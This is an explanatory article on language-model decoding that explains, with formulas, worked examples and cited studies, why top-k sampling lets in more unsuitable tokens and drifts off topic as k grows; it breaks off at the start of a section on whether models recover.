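# Why top-k sampling drifts off topic as k grows

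## What is top-k sampling, and what counts as drifting off topic?

Top-k sampling is a method for generating text with a language model one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It draws each token at random from the k tokens that the model rates most probable. The user picks k, usually once for a whole text. A larger k makes the text more varied and less predictable, and in the experiments that have varied k, the text also resembles its prompt less.

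### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for". The network first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. With $u_x$ for the score of token $x$,

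$$P(x) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{\sum_y e^{u_y}}$$

A language model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary given the text so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified example with a four-word vocabulary, "all" has the highest probability at 0.44, followed by "the" at 0.33.

A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Once "all" is added, for example, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Researchers call this loop autoregressive generation. The model conditions on every token already in the text, good or bad.

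The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It always gives the same text for the same prompt, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often quite repetitive. It also can't change a token after choosing it. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts and keeping those with the highest total probability. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) say the number of texts kept, called the beam width, is usually five to ten. Both rules aim at probable text, and the literature groups them as likelihood-maximizing decoding.

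Full sampling draws each token from the whole next-token distribution, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up about 8 times in 100. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The problem with full sampling is the tail, the many tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Over a long text, full sampling picks tail tokens often enough to produce weird sentences.

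Temperature reshapes the distribution before the decoder draws a token. The decoder divides every score by a number τ and then applies softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between probable and improbable tokens, and as τ approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution. Every token keeps some probability, though at low temperatures most have a negligible amount.

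### The top-k rule

Top-k sampling does remove tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define it as follows. Let $V^{(k)}$ be the set of the k most probable next tokens, and let $Z$ be their total probability, which is the retained mass:

$$Z = \sum_{x \in V^{(k)}} P(x)$$

The method then draws from a new distribution,

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in V^{(k)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

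Dividing by $Z$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. The first four columns below come from Jurafsky and Martin's example, and the last two show the results of applying the top-k formula to it.

| Next word | Score | Full sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k=2 | Top-k, k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
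| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With k=2, the retained tokens have a total probability of 0.77, so the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.44/0.77, or 0.57. The odds between "all" and "the" stay at four to three, as under full sampling. Temperature changes those odds. Practitioners have often combined the two methods, applying temperature first and then the top-k cutoff.

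At k=1 only the top token survives, and top-k sampling is greedy decoding. At k equal to the vocabulary size nothing goes, and it is full sampling. See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, accordingly treat k as a dial between the two. Most values in actual use sit very close to the greedy end, at least by count. OpenAI's GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so k=40 admits fewer than one token in a thousand. (By probability the picture is different, since those 40 tokens may hold most of the distribution or rather little of it.)

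### Where the method came from

Top-k sampling is usually credited to Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. They collected about 300,000 stories that Reddit users had written in response to premises, and trained models to do the same. The premises averaged 28 words and the stories 735. Beam search produced short, generic sentences and phrases repeated from the training set. Sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes produced very unlikely words, and they argued that these did lasting damage to the story because such mistakes were absent from the model's training data. They reduced this risk by sampling each word from the ten most probable.

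Fan and colleagues also used the phrase "drift off topic", but for the tendency of models at the time to ignore the premise, not for an effect of sampling. They addressed it by changing the architecture and by having the system generate a premise before the story, and they used top-k sampling to fix a different problem. The suspicion that k itself is related to drift came a little later.

Top-k sampling became widely known through GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI used it with k=40 to generate the sample texts in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), including a widely shared news story about English-speaking unicorns.

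Holtzman and colleagues then gave the same unicorn prompt to the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and tried other decoding methods. Beam search with a width of 32 named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the name endlessly. Full sampling turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and had a professor remark on being interviewed by TV reporters. Top-k sampling was meant to avoid roughly these two failures, repetition and drifting away from the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin still list it in 2026 as one of three standard ways to modify full sampling, along with temperature and nucleus sampling, a later method that keeps however many tokens it takes to reach a set total probability.

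### Open-ended text and translation

None of this matters much for a task such as translation. The French sentence "L'amitié est magique" has only a handful of acceptable English translations, all on the same subject. Holtzman and colleagues call such tasks, which include summarization, directed generation. Systems usually use beam search for them, because the input constrains the output so tightly that repetition and blandness are less of a problem.

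Open-ended generation covers stories, continuations of an article, and most chat. The prompt narrows what may follow but leaves much open, and Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) observe in *MAUVE* that there is no single correct output to compare with. Some tasks fall in between, such as the dialogue systems Holtzman and colleagues mention, which help a user toward a fixed goal. Drift is a problem of open-ended generation, where a story may change its subject for good reasons, whereas a translation that changes the subject is wrong.

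### What counts as topic drift

Topic drift is a continuation's move to a subject that the prompt and the earlier text do not lead to. Other failures often occur alongside it, so an invented case may help to separate them. Suppose the prompt is "To fix a puncture, first take the wheel off the bicycle." Four bad continuations:

- Drift: "The flag of India has a wheel at its centre. India became independent in 1947, and its first prime minister was Jawaharlal Nehru."
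- Repetition: "Then take the wheel off the bicycle. Then take the wheel off the bicycle. Then take the wheel off the bicycle."
- Factual error: "Then pull out the inner tube, which is made of solid steel, and look for the hole."
- Ungrammatical text: "Then tube the inner out pull and hole for the look."

Every sentence in the drifting continuation is true and grammatical, and none repeats another. Each step has some link to the one before it, from wheel to flag and from flag to country. A reader can see the fault only by comparing the passage with the request for help with a puncture.

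OpenAI made similar distinctions in 2019, when it listed repetitive text, errors about the world (the model sometimes wrote of fires burning under water) and "unnatural topic switching" as separate failures of GPT-2. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged human-written passages in nine controlled ways to test which automatic measures would detect the damage. Topic drift was one of the nine, separate from repetition, contradiction and shuffled word order. They class it with the failures that leave text fluent from sentence to sentence but incoherent as a whole.

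Drift and gibberish can overlap in the output of real models. In *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a model continued a sentence about a bat flying out of a cave by explaining that Batman is a fictional superhero, which is clearly drift. The same model, given a sentence about a bank collapsing, ended with "nobody knows where death comes from", which is as much gibberish as drift. The Batman case also shows that drift does not need an improbable word, since Batman is strongly associated with "bat". *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) calls a sequence ambiguous when its most probable next tokens include some from the current topic and some from outside it. A small k does not prevent drift at an ambiguous point, because the tokens that lead off topic are already among the most probable.

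The boundary between on and off topic is not sharp. One of Fan and colleagues' example premises is "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", and its story opens with a light breeze carrying the scent of dust and old stone. That first sentence mentions none of the three characters, yet no reader would call it off topic, and the Warrior arrives in the next one. A strict test of shared words would wrongly mark the opening as off topic.

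Drift also depends on what the text is compared with. Some researchers compare a continuation with its prompt. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares the beginning of the generated text with its end, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Its drift score, where lower is better, was above 0.88 for every generation method across 50 prompts. That score is hard to interpret on its own, because two good paragraphs on the same subject also share fairly few words.

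### The measures

Researchers who vary k report a mixed set of numbers, and most of them measure something other than topic.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the text is about as hard for the model to predict as a sequence in which each token is picked from 12 equally likely ones. Holtzman and colleagues computed perplexity with the same GPT-2 model that generated the machine-written texts. Human writing scored 12.4, greedy decoding 1.5 and full sampling 22.7, so they aimed for a perplexity close to the human figure. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that generated text is good, and a fluent text on the wrong subject can have an ordinary perplexity.

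Distinct-n and self-BLEU both measure variety. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. The phrase "take the wheel off take the wheel off" has eight words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 is 50%. In See and colleagues' data, human stories cut to 150 words have a distinct-1 of 60%. Self-BLEU measures how much generated texts resemble one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the n-grams a text shares with one or more human reference texts. BLEU itself is a poor fit for open-ended text, since a good story need not resemble any particular reference. Self-BLEU uses the other generated texts as references, so a high value means the outputs are similar.

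MAUVE and HUSE both measure how close a body of machine text is to human text. For MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues use a language model to turn each text into a vector, group the vectors into clusters, and compare how the human and machine texts spread over the clusters. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions match. For HUSE, people rate how typical each text seems, and a classifier then labels each text as human or machine using only those ratings and the model's probabilities. The more often the classifier is wrong, the higher the score. Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate each of 200 texts for each decoding method.

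Pairwise human preference, in which judges see two texts and say which is better, is the simplest of these measures. Fan and colleagues showed each of 400 pairs of stories to five judges, without revealing which system wrote which story, and the judges chose the stories written from a generated premise 67% of the time.

Only prompt similarity measures topic directly. It is the cosine similarity between a vector for the prompt and a vector for the continuation, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers often call it "coherence". See and colleagues represent each sentence as a weighted average of its word vectors, then average the similarity over every pair of story and prompt sentences.

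## Why does a larger k let unsuitable words in?

At some points in a text only one or two next words make sense, and at others thousands do, but top-k sampling keeps the same number of candidates at both. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives examples from GPT-2. When a document begins with "Donald", the large version of the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and reasonable alternatives such as "was" share the remaining 0.04 with the rest of the vocabulary. After "The", by contrast, nucleus sampling keeps more than ten thousand candidates. In a more recent example from *Min-k Sampling* (2026), where few words fit, the candidates ranked below thirteenth after "The capital of France is" include noise.

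Holtzman and colleagues argue against a fixed k because the number of reasonable next tokens varies from step to step. They call a distribution peaked when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability, and flat when tens or hundreds of tokens are about equally reasonable. A small k excludes most of the good candidates when the distribution is flat, which makes the text bland. When the distribution is peaked, a large k lets in unsuitable tokens because there are fewer than k suitable ones.

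An unsuitable token, in what follows, is one that a competent writer would not put next. It may break the grammar, state something false or open a new subject, so only some unsuitable tokens lead straight off topic. (The others can still do so indirectly, through their effect on later steps.)

### Two steps, worked through

Two invented sampling steps illustrate the probabilities involved. In the first, the distribution is peaked, and only three tokens are suitable, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.02. The tokens ranked 4 to 40 have a total probability of 0.010, those ranked 41 to 640 have 0.015, and the rest of the vocabulary has 0.015. In the second, the distribution is flat, with 500 suitable tokens at 0.0018 each, followed by 5,000 unsuitable ones at 0.00002 each.

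With k=40 on the peaked step, the 40 tokens kept have a total probability of 0.97, and the unsuitable ones account for 0.010 of it. After rescaling, the chance of drawing an unsuitable token is 0.010/0.97, or about 1.0%. The other percentages are calculated the same way.

| | k=3 | k=40 | k=640 | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked step: chance of an unsuitable token | 0 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
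| Flat step: chance of an unsuitable token | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Flat step: suitable tokens shut out | 497 | 460 | 0 | 0 |

No single k suits both the peaked step and the flat step. k must be 3 or less to keep every unsuitable token out of the peaked step, but 500 or more to keep every suitable token on the flat step. At k=640, the peaked step is about eight times as likely as the flat step to produce an unsuitable token, even though the flat step looks more uncertain.

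With k=40, the least probable token kept on the flat step has a probability of 0.0018. On the peaked step, that probability is at most 0.00027, since 37 of the tokens kept share a total of 0.010. The cutoff is therefore looser on the peaked step, where it should be stricter because only three tokens are suitable. Nucleus sampling with p=0.95 would keep exactly those three.

### What rescaling does

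Holtzman and colleagues add that rescaling raises the probability of the inappropriate candidates. This is true compared with full sampling, but it doesn't explain why a larger k does more harm, because the increase shrinks as k grows. Rescaling multiplies each kept token's probability by 1/Z, where Z is the retained probability mass. On the peaked step, this factor is 1.031 at k=40, 1.015 at k=640, and 1 under full sampling. An unsuitable token at rank 10 therefore becomes slightly less likely as k rises from 40.

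What grows is the total share of such tokens, because more of them get in. Suppose the suitable tokens rank first and hold a total probability of $G$. Once k is large enough to include them all, the chance of an unsuitable token is

$$1 - \frac{G}{Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the retained mass at that k. Since $Z_k$ only rises with k, so does the chance, until it reaches $1 - G$ under full sampling.

A larger k lets in more unsuitable words only where the tokens it adds are worse than the ones already there. If one of the 40 most probable tokens on the flat step were unsuitable, and the tokens added by raising k from 40 to 400 were all suitable, the chance of sampling the unsuitable token would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%.

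Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, give an exact measure of how much changing k affects a single step. Because the 40 most probable tokens are always among the 640 most probable, one draw can often serve both settings. If a token drawn with k=640 is in the top 40, it is used for both. Otherwise, a second draw from the top 40 gives the token for k=40. The two results differ with probability $1 - Z_{40}/Z_{640}$. On the peaked step this is 1.5%, and the k=640 token is worse every time they differ. On the flat step it is 92%, and nearly all the new words are suitable. The same increase in k can therefore make a text much more varied while making each step only a little less reliable, but the small risks add up over hundreds of steps.

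### How real steps compare

Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, measured how much the number of suitable words varies. They arranged the sentences of English Wikipedia into a tree that lists, for each sentence opening, every word that follows it there. For 593 openings, they then counted how many of a model's top candidates are needed to include all of those words. The number varied drastically from one opening to the next.

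One measure of a cutoff's risk is the number of excess tokens it keeps divided by the number needed, so keeping 60 tokens where 10 would do gives a risk of 5. Across seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-70B, top-k sampling reached an average risk of 1 at a k of 14 or 15, and 5 at a k of about 60. Even at the larger k, it kept on average only about 30% of the candidates that the openings required, so the same k was far too large for some openings and far too small for others.

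These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because risk counts tokens and ignores their probability. In the worked example, k=40 on the peaked step has a risk above 12 but only a 1% chance of a bad draw. The required number is also sensitive to outliers, since one odd word in Wikipedia that a model ranks 5,000th raises it to 5,000. All the openings are the first few words of a sentence, where writers have more freedom than they do later.

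Li, Su and colleagues (2025) provide the closest measurement for probabilities in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, over reasoning problems with known solutions and recorded where it ranked the token that came next. At steps where the top candidate had a probability above 0.8, that candidate was right 90.7% of the time and the second 3.9%, which leaves about 5% for all the lower ranks together. These figures are close to those in the invented peaked step.

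Li and colleagues dispute the usual reading of flat steps, though. A flat distribution may mean that many words would do, or that only one is right and the model doesn't rank it clearly above the others. In the second case, a larger set of candidates lets in more wrong words. Part of their evidence is weak, because they count only the token in the reference solution as correct, so any step with several good continuations looks full of mistakes. But in a more direct test, they sampled randomly only at the flattest steps and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. This did not improve accuracy.

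Another of their results suggests that the tail does most of its harm outside the flattest steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter model answered grade-school maths problems by majority vote over eight attempts. Full sampling got 30.2% right. Taking the top token whenever its probability was below 0.3, and sampling freely otherwise, got 31.2%. Dropping every token with a probability below 0.05, at all steps, got 39.2%. Removing all the randomness from the flattest steps gained one point, so most of the nine points gained by dropping unlikely tokens must come from steps where the top token was more likely. This fits Holtzman and colleagues' argument about peaked steps, at least for a small model on problems with one right answer.

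### Why the tail is unreliable

A larger k lets unsuitable words in partly because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. A model can make "purple" very unlikely after "The capital of France is", but not impossible.

Training also discourages the model from giving any word a probability close to zero. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. The loss is therefore very large when a word the model had all but ruled out appears, whereas putting a little probability on thousands of wrong words barely increases it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that training often passes over the data only once, so the model is always hedging against text it has not yet seen. The data also contain little to separate rare continuations from impossible ones, because a word that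 belongs in a given context once in a million times will, in practice, be missing from that context in the data, just like a word that never belongs there.

Holtzman and colleagues call the tail unreliable because its tens of thousands of tokens are over-represented in the aggregate.

Hewitt and colleagues turn this into a formula. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution $P^*$ and a smoothing distribution $Q$ that is close to uniform:

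$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P^* + (1 - \lambda)\, Q$$

Hewitt and colleagues explain truncation as a way to undo smoothing, a technique used in older models that counted sequences of a few words. Those models gave zero probability to any sequence missing from their data, so researchers deliberately added a little probability everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues show that a five-word model of this kind writes locally coherent text without smoothing, but with smoothing it produces nonsense as soon as it draws a word that only the smoothing allowed. In their account, truncation is meant to recover the set of words to which the true distribution $P^*$ gives any probability.

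The mixture explains the failures of full sampling better than those of k=640. Suppose smoothing made up 20% of the distribution, the most that the paper's example value for λ allows, and were uniform over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The 637 extra candidates on the peaked step would then hold about 0.25% of the probability. For a moderate k to do much harm, some bad tokens must rank much higher than they would under uniform smoothing. The paper also assumes that models estimate flat distributions better than peaked ones, which it calls tenuous. Li and colleagues' results on reasoning problems suggest the opposite.

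Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe one source of errors that can reach the higher ranks. A model computes the score of every token in its vocabulary from a single list of numbers that summarizes the context, roughly 700 to 1,200 of them in the models they worked with. Fifty thousand scores computed from a thousand numbers can't all vary independently, so a context that raises one token's score also raises others, whether or not they fit. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

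Finlayson and colleagues also prove that a cutoff can remove every token that the true distribution excludes. Suppose the model gives each suitable token at least 96% of its true probability. The suitable tokens then total at least 0.96, so no unsuitable token can have more than 0.04. Keeping only the tokens above 0.04 therefore removes every unsuitable one. On the peaked step in the worked example, this rule also drops two of the three suitable tokens, and on the flat step it drops every token. The proof applies to a minimum probability, which a fixed k does not provide (see the 0.0018 and 0.00027 above).

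A cutoff by rank or probability cannot remove a bad token and keep a good one that the model ranks below it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore built a sampler that uses the structure of the final layer to reject some high-ranking tokens and keep some lower ones. In cautious settings it raised the MAUVE scores of all four sizes of GPT-2 by about two to three points, but human judges preferred it only by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another, with the rest ties. The bottleneck seems to be a real source of error but probably not the main one. *Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) similarly objects that one feature of the architecture may not account for errors with such a broad range of sources.

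### Recall and precision

*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2023) describes truncation as giving up some recall to gain precision. Recall here is the share of what people might write that the model can produce, and precision is the share of the model's output that is good. The training loss rewards recall, for the reason given above. Readers care more about precision, because they remember a bad passage but don't notice the absence of a sentence the model couldn't write.

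In the worked example, increasing k from 40 to 640 on the flat step raises recall from 8% to 100% of the suitable tokens and lowers precision by 0.3%. On the peaked step, the same change lowers precision by 1.5 points without raising recall.

Meister and colleagues tested the idea on two sizes of GPT-2 and on the similar GPT-Neo, with top-k and four other sampling methods. As a stand-in for the true distribution, they used GPT-J, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the smaller models. They measured precision with the cross-entropy $-\sum_x q(x) \log r(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution after truncation and $r$ is GPT-J's. It is high when $q$ favours tokens that are unlikely under GPT-J. For recall they swapped $q$ and $r$, which gives a high value when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under GPT-J. Heavier truncation generally improved precision and worsened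 recall.

Intermediate settings produced the best text, as judged by MAUVE. Precision alone hardly correlated with MAUVE, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.08. The reverse KL divergence, a related measure that also rewards a varied distribution, correlated much more strongly, at −0.73 to −0.80 (negative because a lower divergence is better). Replacing GPT-J with human text weakened this correlation to between −0.25 and −0.50, so some of the agreement probably reflects what language models have in common.

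### Is there a theory behind a fixed k?

Top-k sampling began as a practical fix, and attempts to justify it mathematically came years later. Chen and colleagues analyse decoding as a game. One player chooses the probabilities for drawing the next token. An opponent then chooses the true distribution, which can be anything within a set distance ε of the model's, to minimise the average log probability of the drawn tokens. Within that distance, the opponent can lower any one token's probability by up to ε. A token with a model probability of ε or less could therefore have a true probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the first player must never draw it. Chen and colleagues prove that removing the least probable tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest is approximately the best strategy.

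The proof assumes that the model is never wrong by more than ε at any step, and that its errors are the worst possible within that limit. It supports truncation in general, but it directly rules out only tokens at or below a certain probability, and the number of these depends on the step. With ε=0.001, it rules out all 5,000 unsuitable tokens on the flat step and leaves the 500 suitable ones eligible.

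Chen and colleagues also warn against an easier kind of proof. It isn't hard to invent a penalty under which top-k comes out as the best method, but the result then doesn't explain why anyone should want that penalty. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, take roughly this route, and their result is still informative because of what it implies about k. They look for the distribution $q$ that minimizes

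$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of tokens with } q > 0)$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution, KL measures how far $q$ departs from it, and λ (a different λ from the one in the smoothing formula) is a fixed cost for each token kept. For any given set of tokens, the best $q$ is $p$ divided by the retained mass $Z$, and the divergence is then $-\log Z$. The k most probable tokens have the largest $Z$ of any k tokens, so they are the ones to keep. This is exactly the top-k rule, including the rescaling.

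The same formula gives the best k. Adding a token helps as long as it raises $\log Z$ by more than λ. With λ=0.002, the best k keeps all 500 suitable tokens on the flat step and between three and eight on the peaked one. Noarov and colleagues therefore let k change at every step, up to a maximum of 50 in their experiments.

The theory assumes that the model's own distribution is the right target, so with λ=0 the best method is full sampling. The proof assumes a preference for fewer tokens. It also assumes that the penalty for an extra candidate is the same at every step, which is incompatible with a fixed k. For k=40 to be the best choice on both of the worked steps, the penalty would have to be more than eighty times as large on the flat step, where an extra candidate is harmless, as on the peaked step.

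## How does one unsuitable word become a change of topic?

Each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next one. Nothing marks an odd word as a mistake, so it makes odd continuations more probable.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the smallest GPT-2 continues a Wikipedia passage, sampling with k=100. The passage is about an officer whose ship could not get past the Union blockade of Savannah in the American Civil War. The continuation soon mentions a bombardment by a "naval warplane", a kind of aircraft that was not built until decades later. The rest of the printed excerpt does not return to the blockade. It moves on to a damaged ship, an early American merchant vessel and a residence in Savannah, and ends with Jefferson dying in 1816 and being buried at the family home.

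An odd token can do two kinds of damage. It raises the probability of words that go with it, as "warplane" does for "bombardment", and this can carry the text to a new subject. It also makes the context less like the training data. During training, the model predicts each token from text written by people, a procedure known as teacher forcing, but during generation it predicts from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and worry that predictions get worse in unfamiliar contexts, leading to more odd tokens. Holtzman and colleagues were describing this second kind of damage when they wrote that GPT-2 under full sampling was "confusing itself", since its text was harder to predict than human text.

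### The compounding model

Suppose every step has the same chance $e$ of producing an unsuitable token, whatever came before. The chance that $n$ steps produce none is $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

At the peaked step above, the risk of sampling an unsuitable token was 1.0% at k=40 and 2.5% at k=640. The table shows the chance of sampling at least one over a run of such steps.

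| Number of peaked steps | k=40 | k=640 | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 34% |
| 100 | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of at least one slip passes one half after 67 steps at k=40 and after 27 steps at k=640. In long texts this chance is close to one at both settings, but slips are still more frequent at k=640, with about 2.5 per hundred steps compared with 1.0 at k=40.

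The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time must fail on long outputs, since with a 1% error rate only 37% of 100-token texts would be free of errors. Using it to predict drift requires assuming that the risk is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. Without recovery, nearly every 500-step text at k=40 would be spoiled, and a cutoff of 40 would hardly have been worth using.

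### Does one error make the next more likely?

If errors feed on one another, the independent model is too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple version of the feedback. Let $q_t$ be the risk at step $t$, $\bar q$ the risk when everything before it is correct, and $c$ the strength of the effect of earlier errors:

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

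The second form follows because each step's risk is $1 + c$ times the risk at the step before. With $\bar q$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.02, the risk at step 100 is about 7%. The 0.02 is only an illustration, because the paper presents the recurrence as a qualitative picture and does not estimate $c$ from data. The recurrence also assumes that the harm from an error never fades.

Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate. They adapted a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If a model's average error per step on human text is $\epsilon$, its total error over $T$ steps of its own text lies between $T\epsilon$ if errors don't accumulate and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. They generated up to 512 tokens from each of 20,000 prompts with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. The total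 error grew faster than linearly with length, and they call the growth near-quadratic. But at k=100 it was only 35% above the no-accumulation figure, far below the worst case.

Their comparison of decoding rules fits poorly with the idea that randomness starts the spiral. Beam search had the largest excess, at 70%, followed by greedy decoding at 61% and full sampling at 39%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, the most random rule, had the smallest, at 25%. The measure probably responds more to repetition than to drift, since beam search and greedy decoding also produced by far the most repetitive text. It records how far GPT-2's predictions differ from those of its fine-tuned copy, and two such closely related models may well make similar predictions even when a text has drifted off topic.

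A more direct check compares a model's uncertainty on its own text with its uncertainty on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that uncertainty per step rises sharply as models generate longer texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program, and sampled up to 1,024 more without top-k or any other cutoff. The models' uncertainty kept rising with length on their own text, while their average loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

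Scaling up hardly helped with prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data, though code improved faster. They explain this with a toy model that draws tokens at the rates they appeared in training and derails permanently if it ever draws one that appeared only once. Prose has so many rare words that more data keeps adding new ones, so the derailment rate falls very slowly. Code has fewer rare words, so its rate falls faster. This matches the measured pattern fairly well and supports the idea that rare tokens cause the derailment. The toy model can't test whether texts recover, because it assumes they don't.

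Top-k divides by the retained mass at every step, so rescaling also accumulates over a text. In the worked example, it multiplies the text's probability by 1/0.97 for each peaked step and by 1/0.072 for each flat one. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that the resulting distortion can grow in proportion to the text's length. They built versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that rescale once for the whole text, and tested them on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, these versions scored worse on MAUVE than the ordinary ones. Accumulated rescaling is therefore unlikely to cause the drift, although MAUVE does not measure topic.

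### Surprise as k grows and as the text grows

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) worked out how k affects predictability, then followed texts over a long stretch. They use surprise, the $-\log_2$ of a token's probability, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. The average surprise of the tokens a sampler draws, scored by the model's full distribution, is a cross-entropy, and 2 raised to that average is the perplexity.

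Their theory assumes Zipf's law, under which the token at rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $1/i^s$, with $s$ close to 1. The surprise at rank $k$ is then $s\log_2 k$ plus a constant, which rises quickly at first and slowly later. Averaging over the $k$ tokens that top-k keeps gives

$$H(k) = \frac{s}{H_{k,s}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\log_2 i}{i^s} + \log_2 H_{N,s}, \qquad H_{k,s}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^s}$$

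where $N$ is the vocabulary size. With $s=1.1$ and $N=50{,}000$, the values they use for illustration, the formula gives 2.8 bits at k=1, 5.1 at k=40, 6.9 at k=640 and 9.3 for the whole vocabulary. The first 39 extra tokens add 2.3 bits, and the next 600 add only 1.8. Moving k from 5 to 20 therefore changes a text far more than moving it from 505 to 520. Basu and colleagues saw the same shape in 200-token texts from GPT-2.

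However, the formula overstates the level of surprise. Basu and colleagues measured about 5.4 bits for GPT-2 without any cutoff, well below the formula's 9.3, presumably because many real steps are much more peaked than a Zipf curve with this exponent. The formula also describes only one step at a time. Surprise would rise with k in the same way even if each word had no effect on later ones, so the theory alone is not evidence of feedback.

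Basu and colleagues found evidence of feedback by tracking cross-entropy as generated texts grew longer. At each setting, they generated ten 900-token texts from the same opening. At large k, cross-entropy kept rising and the text became less coherent, which they call the confusion trap. At small k, it fell and the text began to repeat itself, which they call the boredom trap. At moderate settings, it levelled off, as it did in the human continuation.

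Both traps depend on the model using its own output as input. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it occurs, for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. A small k leaves few alternatives that could break the loop, while a large k makes loops easy to escape but gives the sampler more chances to draw something strange. Ten texts from a single opening, written by a 117-million-parameter model, are a small experiment, but the result without a cutoff agrees with the rising curves that Cao and colleagues found on far larger models.

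Cross-entropy, or average surprise, does not measure whether a text stays on topic, because a text that drifts can be easier to predict than a human text that keeps to its subject. Basu and colleagues used an opening paragraph about Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing in 1943. The human continuation averaged 5.3 bits of surprise and stayed with Shannon throughout. One machine continuation averaged 3.9 bits, but it began with Shannon keeping a diary and ended with American intervention in Afghanistan.

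### Do models recover?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that errors accumulate at all. They reasoned that if a model's own output made its later writing worse, replacing that output with human text should make the later writing better. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia, gave it a 20-token opening followed by either human text or text it had generated, and had it write 20 more tokens.

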